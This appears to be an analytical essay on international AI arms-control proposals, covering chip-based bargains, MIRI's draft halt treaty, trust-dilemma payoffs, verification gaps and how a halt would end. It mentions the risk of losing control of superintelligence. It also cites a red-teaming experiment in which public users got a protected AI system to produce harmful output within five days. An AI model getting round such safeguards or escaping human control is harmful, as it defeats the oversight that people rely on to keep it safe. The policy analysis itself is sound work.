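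Because the value of AI increases gradually with capability, a country that gives up the best model can still gain a great deal from the second best. This makes the bargain easier for most states to accept, but it also leaves negotiators without an obvious line between what to restrict and what to allow. The NPT could define a nuclear-weapon state by a test explosion. An AI treaty would probably have to use an amount of training compute, and a fixed amount can train a more capable model every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Belfield expects the regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ to rise over time so that it covers only the largest models, but a threshold meant to keep a particular dangerous capability from spreading would have to fall.

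### What open-weight models change

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that chip controls would lose much of their purpose if open models could replace closed ones for most business, criminal and military uses. Open models can now largely replace closed ones for business. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a country could have a good model without joining an agreement, which makes access to a US company's servers a weak reason to join.

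Open models are weaker substitutes in the most dangerous uses. In the US and British tests of cyber capabilities, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as top US models. But open models have been improving quickly, and once a company publishes a dangerous one, nobody can recall it.

Chip controls would do little at that point to stop a small group. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and would fit on a single server with eight H200 chips, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $240,000. The Secure Chips Agreement restricts large purchases, and eight chips would not count as one. Hendrycks and colleagues would track every high-end chip, which might catch a group that bought the server, but the group could instead rent one under a false name.

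A government that wants AI throughout its economy needs far more computing power. Suppose one eight-chip server can run 100 AI agents at a time. A country that wanted an agent for each of a million office workers would need 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips, about as much computing power as Huawei's campus at Horinger. It could download the model for free, but it could not hide an order for that many chips or easily fill it through smugglers.

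Belfield is right about governments, because an agreement based on chips could influence what states do with large data centres. But Horowitz and Kahn are right about terrorists, since keeping dangerous capabilities from everyone else depends on what companies publish. No standards body for aviation or telecommunications can stop a government from letting its companies publish model weights. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to ban the release of models with expert virology skills addresses the right problem, but it works only if every country with a leading open-weight developer agrees.

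That makes China's membership essential, although the proposals give it little reason to join. Belfield thinks the agency would probably have to start without China, partly because Washington fears espionage and Beijing objects to the chip controls. O'Keefe leaves the question open but expects *Chips for Peace* would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed out. China does not yet have such an industry, but its open models are already enough to undermine the part of the bargain that deals with terrorists.

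## Proposed AI deals in which every state stops

Under the chip-based bargains, China would restrict its companies while US companies stay at the frontier. A halt would stop companies in both countries. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The most detailed plan for such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

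### Limits on training, research and chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's plan as a treaty text with a commentary on each article. The treaty would limit the number of operations, or single arithmetic steps, that a developer's chips may perform in training.

| Operations used | Rule |
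|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

The ban applies to models well below the frontier. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit.

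A fixed limit would also weaken every year as training methods improved. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, into training across scattered sites, and into better AI chips. Work on narrow AI, such as systems for medical diagnosis, stays legal.

The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce. US and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of who employs them and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers between them, which makes monitoring more feasible than it sounds. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach without chip inspectors noticing.

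The rules on chips are more practical. Within 120 days, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house the chips at a declared site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner just below the threshold could break the lower limit but would struggle to break the upper one. At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and rerun some of the work operators reported. Training passes far more data between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could keep a site from training. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

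People could still run existing models, including those above the limit, and owners would keep their chips. This exemption looks riskier than it did in 2025. Scher and colleagues judged that the models available that August did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and warned that once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Since then, Mythos has shown how dangerous an existing model can be, so a halt starting now would probably need the more intrusive controls that the draft is meant to avoid.

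### Equal limits for members, denial for outsiders

Every member would accept the same limit. The United States would give up the most because it is ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of its lead among the plan's drawbacks.

The limits would apply to the United States and China as well as to everyone else, but control of the agreement would be much less equal. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council, and each would have a veto. They could invite other states to join the council or attend some of its sessions, but only the council could amend the treaty.

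The draft works as a nonproliferation regime towards states that don't join. Members would normally refuse to sell these states AI chips or chipmaking machines. Even sales of ordinary chips of the 28-nanometre generation or newer, which go into phones and cars, would need permission. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with states outside it. Another suggestion is to make researchers who move abroad to continue banned work liable to arrest.

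States that join would get access to chips and the members' shared computing clusters, and poorer states would also get technical help. For a country with no frontier laboratory, this benefit sharing comes close to a nonproliferation bargain, except that the leading states would have stopped too.

If a state refused to join and kept developing AI, members would start with sanctions, but the draft allows them to sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. The council would review such an attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, and point out that gathering chips in a few declared sites makes them easier to disable. After the strikes on Iran's declared nuclear sites, many governments will see that as a reason to stay out.

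Leaving would also be hard. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. The NPT requires three months' notice and lets the departing state keep what it has built.

These terms are severe because a partial halt would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

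### When stopping is the better choice

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign such a deal. They suggest starting with advance notice of large training runs and hotlines, which resemble the incident channel announced in September. How much further the two countries could go depends on what each thinks it would gain by racing.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. But rivals could match a gradual improvement, so only a sudden leap would be decisive, and a sudden leap would leave the least time to learn how to control the system. A race could also provoke a war, and the few people who controlled a superintelligence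 would have enormous power over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers shared restraint to any kind of race but will race if it expects the other to. The order of outcomes for each state, with their illustrative payoffs, is:

both stop (10) > race alone (2) > both race (1) > stop alone (0).

In a prisoner's dilemma the first two outcomes change places:

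race alone > both stop > both race > stop alone.

A state in a prisoner's dilemma does better to race whatever the other does, but in a trust dilemma it does better to stop if it is confident enough that the other will stop too. If *p* is the chance that the other state stops, stopping is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Stopping is therefore better when *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

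The conclusion depends heavily on those payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that winning and keeping control is worth 15, a shared halt 10, and either defeat or loss of control 0. Let *r* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Racing alone is worth 15(1 − *r*), and a race between equals is worth half that to each.

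| *r* | Race alone | Both stop | Both race | Stop alone | Confidence needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 | 10 | 6.75 | 0 | None is enough (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 50% | 7.5 | 10 | 3.75 | 0 | 60% |
| 80% | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 18% |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when *r* rises above one-third. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. At that value of *r*, both states would keep racing.

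But in the example, defeat and extinction are equally bad, as they are in Katzke and Futerman's model of a security-minded state. If losing control were worth −35 instead of 0, the switch would come at 10%. So two governments could agree on the odds but disagree about whether to race, if only one of them considered defeat as bad as extinction.

A state's decision to stop also depends on what it expects its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The United States then builds, even though this risks human extinction. It would hold back if inspections could lower the chance of China building to less than 10%.

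### Whether a wide lead removes the reason to stop

If *r* were 10%, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would expect about 12 from a race, compared with 10 from a halt. Once *r* passes one-third, even certain victory is worth less than 10, so a halt is better however wide the lead. A leader that feared its own technology would therefore have a reason to stop even when it was safely ahead, whereas a leader in that position had little reason to stop in the US–Soviet record.

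The leader would still need more reassurance than the laggard. With *r* at 50%, the leader in this example should stop only if it is at least 73% confident that the laggard will stop too, whereas the laggard needs to be 23% confident that the leader will. The 73% figure is probably too high, because a leader with far more chips could restart if it caught the laggard cheating in time.

A lead might also reduce *r* if the leader used it for safety research. The current lead would allow only months for this work, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

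Katzke and Futerman give another reason to stop, which gets stronger as the gap between the leader and the laggard widens. If the laggard expects to lose, and believes that losing would leave it at the winner's mercy, it may attack the leader's data centres before that happens. It will hold off only if it thinks it can still win, and in a race that close, neither side has time to spare for safety.

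This argument assumes a sudden breakthrough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, expects many small steps that arrive unevenly across fields, so that neither side faces a moment when it must attack or submit. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Both would keep investing in AI and make their power grids, computer networks and other essential systems harder to disrupt.

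In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a unilateral pledge by the United States, the leader in AI, not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made that easy. It could support the pledge by making public commitments, putting up assets that it would forfeit if it broke its word, or training its models to respect other states' sovereignty.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that a penalty that looks large today might mean little to a country with overwhelming power, and that the officials who made the promise might have left office. If China were certain that the United States would gain such power, a pledge would be very hard to believe. But China is probably unsure whether that much power is possible and what Washington would do with it, so a partly credible pledge might be enough to discourage an attack.

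Neither proposal stops development. A US government that worried about war with China but trusted its own engineers would give up much less under either proposal than under a halt, but the proposals would do almost nothing for a government that fears losing control of AI.

### What a halt would give China

Unlike the chip-based bargains, a halt would give China a limit on how far the United States can develop AI. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would also work inside US data centres and could refuse to approve a US training run above 10²² operations. No trailing state in the naval or nuclear treaties had that much say over what the leading state built.

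China might also get better access to chips. The draft includes a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members. Washington could still refuse to sell, but it would have less reason to, because inspectors could see how Chinese buyers used the chips.

Even so, Chinese negotiators could reasonably complain that equal rules would preserve an unequal position. The best existing models are American, and they would stay in use while China was forbidden to train models to match them. The United States could also use its far larger stock of chips to run those models in its economy and armed forces. Huawei would have trouble closing the chip gap, because the draft bans research into better chips and better ways of making them. It is unclear whether "better" means better than the best chip in the world or better than what a country can already make. China could not easily buy chip-making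 equipment either, since sales would need the agreement of the whole council, including the United States.

China refused to freeze its nuclear forces at a disadvantage, and its reasons would also apply to a halt in AI development. The argument for accepting a halt is that it removes a danger that a warhead limit would not, since a runaway American AI would threaten China as much as the United States. A Chinese government that put little weight on that danger would see the halt mainly as a way of freezing China in a weaker position.

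### Would only Washington comply?

Some American critics think a halt would favour China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, predict that US law would make American companies obey, while China's ruling party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They argue that China, which is behind in both models and hardware, would gain by slowing everyone else and secretly speeding up. As precedents, they cite German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms agreements.

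They also consider verification almost impossible, because a country could switch a model from drafting legal briefs to drafting phishing campaigns within hours, and an inspector would see no change in what the country owns. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote their passage on verification.

Unequal compliance is a serious worry. The Soviet Union ran a secret germ-weapons programme for years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later admitted it. A government in an open society with independent courts and a free press would find it harder to keep a secret of that size.

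The MIRI draft predates the article but addresses some of these problems. It relies on foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies rather than Chinese courts, and it offers asylum to people who report violations. It mostly avoids the problem of the legal brief and the phishing campaign because it limits how much computing goes into training, not what people do with a finished model.

At the chip speed the draft assumes, a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100 days on about 12,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000. A run of 10²⁵, ten times the limit, would need only about 1,200 chips over the same period, and they are unsure whether anyone could find a site that small. Intelligence agencies would therefore have a good chance of catching an attempt to match the frontier but could miss a smaller violation.

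The draft also has a serious gap, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires the approval of the whole council. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but would not prove a violation.

Katzke and Futerman answer that a state which believes in the danger has no reason to cheat while others comply. This applies to China only if Beijing believes in the danger. If it thought the risk was small, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and Dodge and Hochberg would be right to expect cheating. China's record does not settle whether it would comply. It closed illegal CFC plants after foreign scientists traced the gas, but it had much less at stake in insulating foam than it would have in superintelligence.

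China also has reason to doubt that the United States would stay in an agreement. American law may prevent secret violations, but it does not stop a president from withdrawing openly, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and skilled workers, and have the United States move as fast as it can. They cite smuggling and cloud rentals as proof that no one could enforce a treaty. Both would weaken their own policy at least as much, since the United States would have to stop them without inspectors in China.

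### How a halt would end

A government is more likely to accept a halt if it knows how the halt could end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties surveyed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) specifies what would count as success and end the treaty. Most specify only how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke proposes a five-year limit on training compute. During that time a new organisation would draw up conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the deal for two years or let it lapse. A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long, so members could respond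 if an outsider began to build one.

| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| If members disagree about raising the limit | The limit stays | The deal ends, unless they agree to extend it |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | Four months |
| What a departing state must give up | Its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Nothing specified |

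A fixed term makes a deal easier to sign, as the NPT's 25-year term did for states that could have built a bomb. But companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the fifth year preparing to race, and the country with more chips at that point would start with an advantage.

A condition based on safety would avoid that problem but is hard to write. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the limit too early.

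Finke assumes that the US lead stays at about its present size. If the lead were wider and the leader's main concern were safety, Finke expects that negotiators would care more about whether a condition measures the real danger and less about whether it is easy to check. That makes sense for the leader, which could wait without much fear of being overtaken. A laggard would have good reason to object, because a condition that nobody can check may in practice let the leader decide when the halt is over.
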